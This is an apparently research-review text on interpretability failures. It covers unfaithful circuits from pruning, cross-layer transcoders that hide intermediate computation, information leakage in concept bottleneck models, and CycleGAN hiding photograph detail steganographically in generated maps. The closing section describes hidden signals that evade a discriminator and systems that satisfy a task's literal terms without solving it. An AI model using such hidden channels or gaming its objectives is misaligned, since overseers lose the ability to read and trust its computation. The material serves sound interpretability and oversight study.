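Making only part of a trained model sparse takes less compute, but it leaves more doubt about where the work is done. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made only the attention layers sparse, after ordinary training, and required the loss to stay at its original level. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, about 0.4% of the attention connections were enough to meet that requirement. The rest may have been redundant, so that removing them lost almost nothing. But the feed-forward layers may also have taken over some of their work, and counting attention connections can't distinguish the two cases.

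### Small circuits that the model does not use

In February 2026 Jacob Drori repeated the experiment on three tasks, with small models trained on simple English stories. In the first task, the model continues a phrase such as "when Leo ran" with a pronoun of the right gender. In the second, it chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. In the third, it decides whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

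The main result largely held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, and the circuits looked readable. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Drori changed the search to set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average value, because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

Drori then tested whether the circuits reflect what the model does, starting with a nonsense task in which the required next token was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the required token. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, but 30 is still a small number. A researcher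 given only that circuit and its loss would conclude that the model had learned the rule.

A circuit for a real task can also give the right answer while leaving out an important step. In the full model, one attention head finds the name by attending to it from the last token. The pronoun circuit includes this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the search kept only value nodes that are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an equal mixture of all tokens contains little except the name.

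Some nodes changed their role when the others were switched off. One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. This change is arguably mild, since the node separates the genders either way. Two other changes are more serious. In a pruned circuit for the two-name task, a node's activation at the last token depends on the gender of the first name and makes "him" more or less likely. In the full model, its activation there does not depend on the first name at all. Another node picks out questions in a pruned punctuation circuit but not in the full model.

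Finally, Drori tested whether circuits behave like the model on new inputs. The search for the two-name circuit used only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules fit those sentences equally well: choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, or choose the one opposite to the second name's gender. The rules differ when both names have the same gender; with two women, the first gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it could not have been relying on the second rule.

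Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting switches and orderings of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. In many of these, the circuit gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender pairs, which means the search had found the wrong rule. All the runs used the same settings, so the account of the model a researcher got would have depended only on chance.

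### How the final LayerNorm helps a small circuit

LayerNorm, which scaled the small activations in SoLU models back up, is also part of the explanation here. A transformer applies a final LayerNorm to rescale its residual stream just before turning it into scores for the next token. If *c* is the part of the stream that favours the right answer and *r* is the number the LayerNorm divides by, the scores depend on *c*/*r*.

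Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in favour of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the LayerNorm divides this by 20 to give 0.5. A circuit with only five of those nodes adds 0.5 in total. But because most other nodes are set to zero, the whole stream is much smaller, and if the LayerNorm divides by 1, the result is again 0.5. The five nodes appear to produce a result that takes a hundred nodes in the full model.

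Drori confirmed that the stream is smaller in the pruned models, then froze the divisors. To do this, Drori ran the full model on the same inputs, saved the number each LayerNorm divides by, and used those numbers in the pruned model. In the example, five nodes would then give only 0.5/20, or 0.025. With frozen divisors, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

However, freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. With freezing, more circuits handled same-gender pairs correctly in the larger of two models, but fewer did in the smaller one. Drori found this surprising and warned that it might be an accident, because all 100 runs for a given model and task used the same tuned search settings. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle.

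The original method has a second amplifier, a scale and a shift that Gao and colleagues fit to the final scores after pruning because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

Drori's findings are cases of masking. The search never alters the model, so it cannot stop the model's computation or move it elsewhere. It improves only the legibility measure, which is the size of a circuit at a given loss. Optimising that measure can produce a neat description of a computation that the model does not perform.

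Drori concludes that the results show a problem with the pruning method and have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The exact node counts may not apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because those used mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thought that replacing pruned activations with averages instead of zeros might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had doubts about averages, though. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get a circuit to work when the supposedly irrelevant nodes could take any value they have on real text.

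A researcher who works on decomposing networks' parameters replied to Drori with a diagnosis and a remedy. In a large network, someone who is free to choose which nodes to switch off can get almost any behaviour from the few that remain, by removing whatever used to cancel their effects. A small example shows how. Four nodes contribute to the score for some answer, on two types of input:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Total |
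|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Input B | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The full model's score is always zero, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. Every node's average is also zero if the two inputs are equally common. Switching off nodes 2 and 4 leaves a circuit that scores +3 on A and −3 on B, which separates them perfectly. The reverse test does not reveal the error, because switching off nodes 1 and 3 also changes the model's output greatly.

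The remedy is to switch off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If nodes 2 and 4 were irrelevant, leaving either or both on would not change the score. But the score on A is 3 with both off, 1 with only node 2 on, 2 with only node 4 on, and 0 with both on. An adversary that picks the worst subset would leave both on. The researcher added that this removes the need to freeze LayerNorms, but that the adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One limit is to make it choose a single subset for a whole batch of inputs.

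### Pruning a finished vision model

Sparse training takes so much compute that deleting weights from an ordinary model would be an attractive substitute. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applies this approach to DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang deleted the weights that contributed least, judging each by its size and the strength of its typical input, and then trained the model briefly to recover lost accuracy. With 70% of the weights gone, accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 80.4%.

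The first version of the study reported that circuits for recognising a single class of image had about 2.5 times fewer edges after pruning, but about as many nodes or more. Neither the neurons nor the features from sparse autoencoders became consistently easier to interpret. A revised version compared the circuits' edge counts with the model's total. An average class's circuit held 22.8% of the model's weights before pruning and 24.2% of the surviving weights afterwards, or 24.9% at 90% sparsity. The circuits had roughly three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, only because the whole model had fewer. Their share of the model's nodes rose slightly, from 15.0% to between 15.6% and 15.9%.

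This is also masking, because circuits look simpler by one measure while the same share of the network takes part in each decision. The revised study trained probes to recognise a class from a few neurons and found no relocation of computation to a wider set of neurons at 70% sparsity, although the first version had described pruning as redistributing computation. In the early layers, probes with eight neurons scored 0.880 after pruning and 0.884 in an unpruned model with the same brief retraining, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

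The study also shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. The brief retraining alone, without pruning, changed most of the measures of neurons, features and explanations at least as much as pruning to 70% did. Because of Drori's result, Zhang kept each LayerNorm from dividing by less than it would in the full model. Without this limit, the pruned models' circuits could come out smaller than the dense model's, although the difference was within the margin of error.

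The circuits contained weights that mattered for their own classes. Zhang took a model immediately after pruning and restored only the deleted weights that lay inside a class's original circuit, a few percent of the total. This undid 93% of the damage to the model's predictions for the classes tested. Restoring as many weights from another class's circuit, or from random nodes, undid at most 42%. A circuit that didn't reflect the model's actual computation would probably fail this test. Zhang had trained the circuits to match the full model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels, which may have helped keep them faithful to the model.

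Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around scarce connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that a dense model has already learned. A third method changes the units. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few positions and writes to a few. In models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, circuits made of these units typically reproduced the same behaviour with fewer edges than circuits made of transcoder features.

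This method avoids one of the problems with Drori's circuits. Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect on the task and keep the highest-ranked ones, so no optimiser searches for a combination of switches that happens to work. The product AB also stays close to the original matrix. If people can explain the new units, the method would remove hidden computation by making the model easier to read, without changing what it computes. But a low edge count alone doesn't establish that people can explain the units, as the vision models show.

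### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test sparse models without extracting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They deleted one weight from the full model and noted where in a text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 candidate rules from those passages, written as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

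If a rule is good, restoring the deleted weight only where the rule applies should repair the model, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply should have no effect. Suppose the loss is 3.00 normally and 3.10 with the weight deleted (real effects are far smaller). If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.01, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 3.09, that recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second, which are both 0.9 here. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

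Under the strictest version, which required a rule to keep working across ten fresh samples of text, these shares of the nonzero weights passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The rules can also be more precise than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers, and its nine incoming weights received separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

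The test deletes one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model, so Drori's objection about cleverly choosing what else to switch off doesn't apply. The result therefore supports the view that sparse training achieves some removal. But the explained weights are still a minority of the nonzero weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most rules depend only on one token or its immediate neighbours, so a weight that tracks whether a string is still open would count as unexplained, even if a person could easily describe it.

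### A deep computation rewritten as a shallow one

Sparsity can also distort a description when the model itself is dense. A transcoder must match a feed-forward layer's output, but it can compute that output differently. In an earlier toy example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a network computes absolute values with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but a transcoder of this network can learn a different mechanism.

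The freedom is greater in a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features each read from one layer but can write to all the later ones. Researchers use these to trace how a model reaches an answer, since one feature can stand for something that several layers would otherwise represent again and again. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), the test case is a two-layer network built by hand to compute

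(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Four neurons in the first layer, two for each pair of inputs, detect the differences. One of them computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 when a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its result is positive only if both pairs differ.

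With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, the answer depends on intermediate results, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. The transcoder's features wrongly suggest that the answer comes straight from the inputs. Ordinary transcoders, trained with one set of features per layer, found the second step.

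The training penalty favours the lookup table because an extra active feature in the second layer adds to the penalty, while having an already active feature write to another layer adds very little. One common penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4.

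This is masking again, this time in the description. The network still performs both steps, but the explanation leaves out the second. A shallow account could seriously mislead anyone trying to tell whether a model reasons its way to an answer or has memorised it.

Evidence from real language models is less conclusive, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, with most of the influence coming from the first two layers. The ordinary version included late features that are active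 on lists of present-tense verbs in many kinds of text. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" in the real licence. In an invented licence, it shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to participles such as "publishing" and "printing". The model therefore seems to use a general mechanism that the cross-layer account leaves out.

The obvious fix is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. One researcher tried this on Qwen 3, another open model, and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

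## Concept bottleneck models and leaked information

With sparse training, people still have to work out afterwards what each neuron or weight represents. With a *concept bottleneck model*, people name the concepts first. The model scores each input on every concept, then predicts the answer from those scores alone, so someone who reads the scores should see everything the prediction depends on. In many of these models, though, the scores also carry information unrelated to their named concepts, and the final stage uses it. Researchers call this *leakage*.

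### The design and three ways to train it

In the original design, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one function turns the input x into concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a second turns the scores into a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). Each score usually lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability that the concept is present. A common test uses photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as "black wings". Users can correct the scores. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 but the wings are brown, a user can set the score to 0, and f computes a new prediction.

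In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels and meets the scores from g only when the model is in use. In *sequential* training, researchers train g first and then train f on its scores. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

task loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the true labels. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network, and a very large λ amounts to sequential training.

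On the bird task, the error rate was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training. On a second task, grading osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, joint training did no better than sequential. Joint training also makes users' corrections less effective, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023).

Joint training can cause leakage because gradient descent can change a concept's score to help f with the task, as long as the score still roughly fits the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for this by comparing models that had a single concept each with a predictor that received the concept's true label. The independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor, but the joint models did better, so their f must have been receiving more information than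 the concept.

### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, also found leakage in sequential training, where g learns the concepts before any training on the task. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore always false, so a model given only the true concept labels would be right 50% of the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

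This is possible because the scores are fractions. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so g might give the 9 a score of 0.03 and the 0 a score of 0.0001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but f can learn which values tend to go with odd digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores correlate with each image's position along the direction in which the images vary most (−0.72 for the "4" score and −0.67 for the "5" score). That position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

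A simpler case comes from Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. They placed four groups of points on a plane, arranged so that the concept says nothing about the task. Suppose g looks only at a point's height and applies a sigmoid to it. The centres of the four groups then get these scores:

| Height | True concept | Correct answer | Score |
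|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | 0 | 0.12 |
| −1 | no | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.88 |

Both answers are equally likely whether or not the concept is present. But the score determines the answer, because 0.12 and 0.73 go with answer 0 while 0.27 and 0.88 go with answer 1. In the experiment, where points scatter around the centres, a classifier given only the scores was right 85.6% of the time.

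Although nobody trained g to help with the answer here, its scores still carry extra information about the input, because each score reflects how far the input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". In the terms used for the earlier cases, this is masking, since the scores are accurate by the usual measure but also carry information outside the named concepts. Small variations in pixels can carry information in a similar way, as when the image translator hid a photograph in a map.

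### Two definitions

*Mutual information*, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, usually measured in bits. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses it to define two forms of leakage. In *task leakage*, the score Ĉ for a concept tells more about the answer Y than the concept's true label C does:

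I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In *leakage between concepts*, the score for concept i tells more about a different concept j than the true label of i does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The right-hand side is often above zero because concepts are related in the world. For example, a bird with black wings is more likely to have dark plumage, and a score for the wings may properly reflect that. Leakage is therefore only the amount by which the left-hand side exceeds the right.

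In the four-group example, I(C; Y) is zero. For points exactly at the centres, I(Ĉ; Y) is one bit, the maximum for an answer with two equally likely values. Real scores vary continuously, so researchers have to estimate these quantities. Comparing the two also gives only a net figure, because a detector that often gets its concept wrong loses some of the information in the true label, and this loss can cancel out a leak of the same size. The same comparison can test more generally whether computation has moved, with similar estimation problems.

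### Rounding the scores to yes or no

If fractions carry the extra information, rounding them should remove it, and Lockhart and colleagues found that it did. Rounding reduced accuracy on the four groups from 85.6% to 49.5%, and in their version of the parity test from 67.3% to 50.5%. With the two missing digits put back, the model with rounded scores was right 59.6% of the time. This is almost exactly the 60% expected from the concepts alone, which determine parity for two digits in ten and leave the model to guess on the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The model with fractional scores reached 64.2%. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely.

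Their parity test is an easy one for rounding, however, because a detector that outputs "no" for every image passes on no information. Rounded scores that are all correct cannot leak either, since they are identical to the true labels. But if g wrongly outputs "black wings" for one brown-winged species, f may learn to recognise the species from that error. The scores have ample capacity for such signals, since 112 yes/no values can carry up to 112 bits and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. In practice, the signals are limited because each one reduces concept accuracy somewhat.

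Mahinpei and colleagues were less optimistic about rounding for another reason. They invented meaningless yes/no concepts, each indicating only which side of a random boundary an image lies on. Even a modest number of these captured more about the images than one might expect. This isn't necessarily leakage by the formal definition, because the true answers can carry the same information. But it means that a concept's usefulness to f is poor evidence that its meaning is related to the task.

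Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, that uncertainty is a strong clue to the answer, and rounding reduced accuracy to 51.9%. They recovered most of the loss by running g repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging. Accuracy rose to 95.2% on that dataset and stayed at chance on the parity test. However, the averaged score seems to count as task leakage, since it contains much more information about the answer than the yes/no label does. The definition therefore covers some information that most users would want.

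### Leakage in four architectures

Later designs represent concepts in richer ways. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these designs on a synthetic benchmark in which a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types. The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, so they know which concepts matter. They deliberately left the concept list incomplete. Whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat affects its type, but the list contains only six particular foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have a shape that isn't on it.

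They measured task leakage and how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. Zero means no excess, and each figure comes from a single training run:

| Architecture | What represents a concept | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | one score | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | a vector of 16 numbers | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
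| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | a probability distribution | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | a score, bypassed until a user corrects a concept | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model has an almost perfect leakage score because it predicts the robot's type from the image, and before any correction, that prediction doesn't pass through the concept scores. Someone who chose an architecture by its leakage score would therefore pick the one whose concepts explain its predictions least.

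Leaked information can also be present in a model but have little effect. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell with 99% accuracy, from the CEM's concept vectors, whether the feet were pointy. Probes trained on the familiar foot shapes were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors contained the missing concept in a form that f, which had also learned from familiar robots, could hardly use.

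To test whether predictions relied on leakage, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded a concept's score to yes or no, which doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present. With human-style concept labels, rounding left the standard model's accuracy unchanged. With concepts that a language model had written and another model had labelled automatically, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 percentage points, the same drop as when the researchers supplied the true answers.

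The effect can be much larger on real photographs. On 25 bird species, the accuracy of a model with automatically labelled concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% after the researchers corrected every concept. The accuracy of a model trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. This was one run, and corrections in the first model set each score to an extreme value, so part of the fall may come from giving f unfamiliar inputs. Still, a model that gets worse when its concepts are corrected can't be using them the way their names suggest.

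### Side channels

When a concept list omits information the task needs, a model can improve its predictions by leaking that information through its concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes/no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least two are present. They trained a joint model with scores for only two of the concepts. The true labels of two concepts determine the answer when they agree, but not when they differ. The best possible predictor using only those labels has an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, of 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

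An obvious remedy is to give the unnamed information its own path to the output, as the sidechannel models mentioned earlier do. The prediction becomes f(ĉ, r), where r is a set of extra activations computed from the input. Researchers call this *side channel* a *residual* path when it carries whatever the concepts leave out. Relocation is then part of the design, because computation that doesn't fit the named concepts can affect the output through r.

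Adding a side channel of free units is meant to keep other information out of the named concepts' scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one free unit for a missing concept, it didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes carried information about the two named ones, whose scores still leaked. The joint loss doesn't reward keeping the two kinds of information apart, and a penalty on the side channel can't stop the named concepts' scores from carrying other information.

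Language models now use this design at scale. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with three paths to its output. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes these paths as about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 discovered during training without labels, and a residual for everything else. The researchers name a discovered concept by looking at the words most closely associated with it.

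Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token's score comes from concepts and the rest from the residual. That 84% includes discovered concepts, which had no names during training, so the share from concepts that people chose in advance could be much smaller. Guide Labs also removed the residual and saw only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence than the 84% that the model relies little on the residual, because a path can contribute little on average and still determine particular answers. Neither result rules out leakage inside the concept scores, which would count towards the concepts' share.

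### Whether leakage is a fault

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the name is wrong. Training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. In principle, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

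They measured how much information a model's internal representation contains about task-relevant properties missing from the concept list. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, an ordinary network's representation removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about these properties, and a concept bottleneck model's removed 18.1%. The bottleneck made little or no difference on two sets of photographs. On one, the figures were 19.8% for the ordinary network and 18.5% for the bottleneck model, and on the bird photographs both were 3.8%. The energy-based design, which leaked almost nothing in the robot benchmark, removed 47.1% of the uncertainty on Shapes3D. The two results come from different tasks and different measures, and it is harder for a model to score well by bypassing the concepts when the measure covers the whole representation.

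The proposed remedy adds a third term to the loss. It pulls the score for a yes/no concept towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, whatever else the image shows. Two birds with black wings should then get the same score for that concept, so the score can carry little other information. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small differences between them less useful as signals.

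At its strongest setting, this term removed all the measured extra information on Shapes3D, and accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. On MPI3D, another set of generated scenes, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The original models' near-perfect scores had depended on leaked information. The conditional claim predicts this result when the unread channel is closed and the readable one can't replace it. On the birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%, but the term removed only part of the extra information, reducing it from 3.8% to 2.4%.

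Almudévar and colleagues see no problem with this loss of accuracy, because it means predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of result, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model can't reliably tell that an animal is a reptile if the list omits "scales", and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to want. On this view, some leakage is *benign*, provided it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects a concept.

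To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term that rewards the right answer when every concept is set to its true value. The main example is a bird classifier with 22 of the 112 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed activations. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts and no side channel. It detected the concepts about equally well and improved more when users corrected them. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

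This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections useless, which had been one of the main complaints against it. It is weaker evidence that the model is as interpretable as its rival. Five large weights are a poor guide to the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The side channel is the most likely source of the bulk of the additional 26 percentage points, so someone reading the 22 scores would not know why the model got those birds right.

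Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems mistaken about the second stage. If f receives only clean concept scores, those scores account for everything f does, including its errors, although they can't account for how g computed them. An incomplete list fails to explain the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer.

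The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the concepts are for. A radiologist who wants an accurate prediction and a way to correct it may be better off with the leaky model. An auditor who needs to rule out reliance on something like the hospital's markings on an X-ray can't do so from the concept scores if other information can reach the prediction by an unnamed path. The two sides are closer on design than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a separate variable for useful information outside the concepts while keeping the strict limit on the named scores. People would then know where the extra information was, though they still couldn't read it.

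## An image translator that hid a photograph in a map

A picture can hold far more hidden information than a list of concept scores. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a pair of networks. One turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turned the maps back into photographs. The returned photographs contained details that the maps seemed to leave out. The first network had written these details into the maps as colour variations too faint to see. Hiding a message inside something that looks innocent is called *steganography*.

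### Two demands on one picture

CycleGAN is a method for learning to translate between two kinds of image without matching pairs. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, used it to turn horses into zebras, turn Monet's paintings into photographs, and make maps. Without pairs, training cannot compare a generated map with the correct one, so it relies on two other requirements.

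One is realism. A separate network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell real maps from generated ones, and the translator's loss is lower when the discriminator gets it wrong. But realism alone would allow a photograph of a harbour to produce a convincing map of a suburb. Zhu and colleagues therefore also required that the original be recoverable, much as a sentence translated from English to French and back should return unchanged. If F turns photographs into maps and G turns maps into photographs, the loss for a photograph x and a map y is

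realism losses + 10 × (‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖)

where the double bars stand for the average difference between two images, pixel by pixel.

This assumes that photographs and maps correspond one to one. But as Chu and colleagues point out, one map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. If the map contains only what street maps show, G can't determine which of these photographs to return.

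Zhu and colleagues note that each round trip in CycleGAN is an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after passing it through a middle layer, and that this middle layer has to look like an image of the other kind. Although CycleGAN wasn't designed to make networks easier to understand, requiring that image to look realistic works like a legibility intervention because it forces the middle of the network into a format people can read.

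A single pixel is enough to show how a network can meet both demands. Suppose a spot on a roof is black (0) or white (255) with equal probability, and a street map draws all roofs in the same grey, 200. Whatever G guesses from that grey, its average error is 127.5. Now suppose F draws the spot as 199 if it is black and 201 if it is white, and G computes

127.5 × (map value − 200) + 127.5

G then returns exactly 0 or 255, and the error is zero. The map still looks uniformly grey. But G has become so sensitive that changing the map by one level out of 256 moves the returned pixel halfway from black to white.

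An image has plenty of room for such a code. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. If each can stay the same or change by one level up or down without anyone noticing, the image can hold about 310,000 extra bits, or 39 kilobytes. A compressed photograph with the same dimensions usually needs less.

### Finding the hidden signal

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it new photographs. In one, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photograph CycleGAN rebuilt from that map had every dot in place. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images. When they amplified the local contrast in a generated map, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked empty. The same treatment revealed no such texture in a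 real map.

They then added random noise to the map and measured how much the returned photograph changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

where z is the noise. V was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that shifted neighbouring pixels together had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph therefore seems to lie in small differences between neighbouring pixels, and much less of it in the broad shapes that people would call the map.

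The noise test is simple and applies to other channels, but on its own it shows only that G depends on faint details, which might have nothing to do with the original photograph. Here the dots that reappear show that the details do carry information from the photograph, because G could have got the dots only from the map.

Chu and colleagues also edited the signal. They pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, recorded how the generated map changed, then repeated this with a tree in another place. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. Each change spread far beyond the tree's position, but the tree still appeared when they kept only the part around it. Adding the change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the signal depends on the map it is hidden in.

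In one test, Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph and used gradient descent to change the pixels of a map, keeping G's weights fixed, until G returned the target. This worked with almost any starting map, and the altered map looked identical to the original. A signal too faint for a person to notice can therefore override the map's visible content in determining G's output.

### Adversarial examples without an attacker

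These altered maps are *adversarial examples*, inputs with a small change that makes a network produce an output someone else has chosen. An attacker usually constructs one by searching for the map y that minimises ‖G(y) − x‖ for some target x. CycleGAN's training minimises ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, which is nearly the same expression. Chu and colleagues conclude that training makes F generate adversarial examples for G.

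An ordinary attacker can't change the target network, but CycleGAN's training also adjusts G, which makes G easier to steer, like the factor of 127.5 in the one-pixel example. The change to the map needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank during training. This is a security problem because anyone who can add a faint pattern to a map can choose what photograph comes out.

Chu and colleagues put "cheat" in quotation marks when they describe what the model learns, and the word does suggest more than happened. As far as anyone knows, neither network had any representation of being watched or any reason to deceive. Gradient descent adjusted both networks to lower one loss, and that loss rewarded keeping information that a street map leaves out. The discriminator worked against the translator only by judging realism, which kept the signal faint even though the discriminator was not trained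 to detect a hidden message. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that it fails to detect the signal because it is never given a real and a generated image of the same content. Similar cases are common enough that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, devote part of a collection of surprising results to systems that meet the literal terms of a task without solving it as intended.

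Later cases show that networks can hide information even when the readable format could show it openly. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, trained CycleGAN to turn masks, simple drawings of where cell nuclei lie, into microscope images and back. A microscope image can show every nucleus in the mask. In one example, the generated image showed only one nucleus, yet the second network still recovered the full mask almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator didn't penalize this because an image with missing nuclei looks just as realistic. Bashkirova and colleagues found signs of hiding even when translating between two computer-generated actors performing the same actions, where each image has one natural partner.

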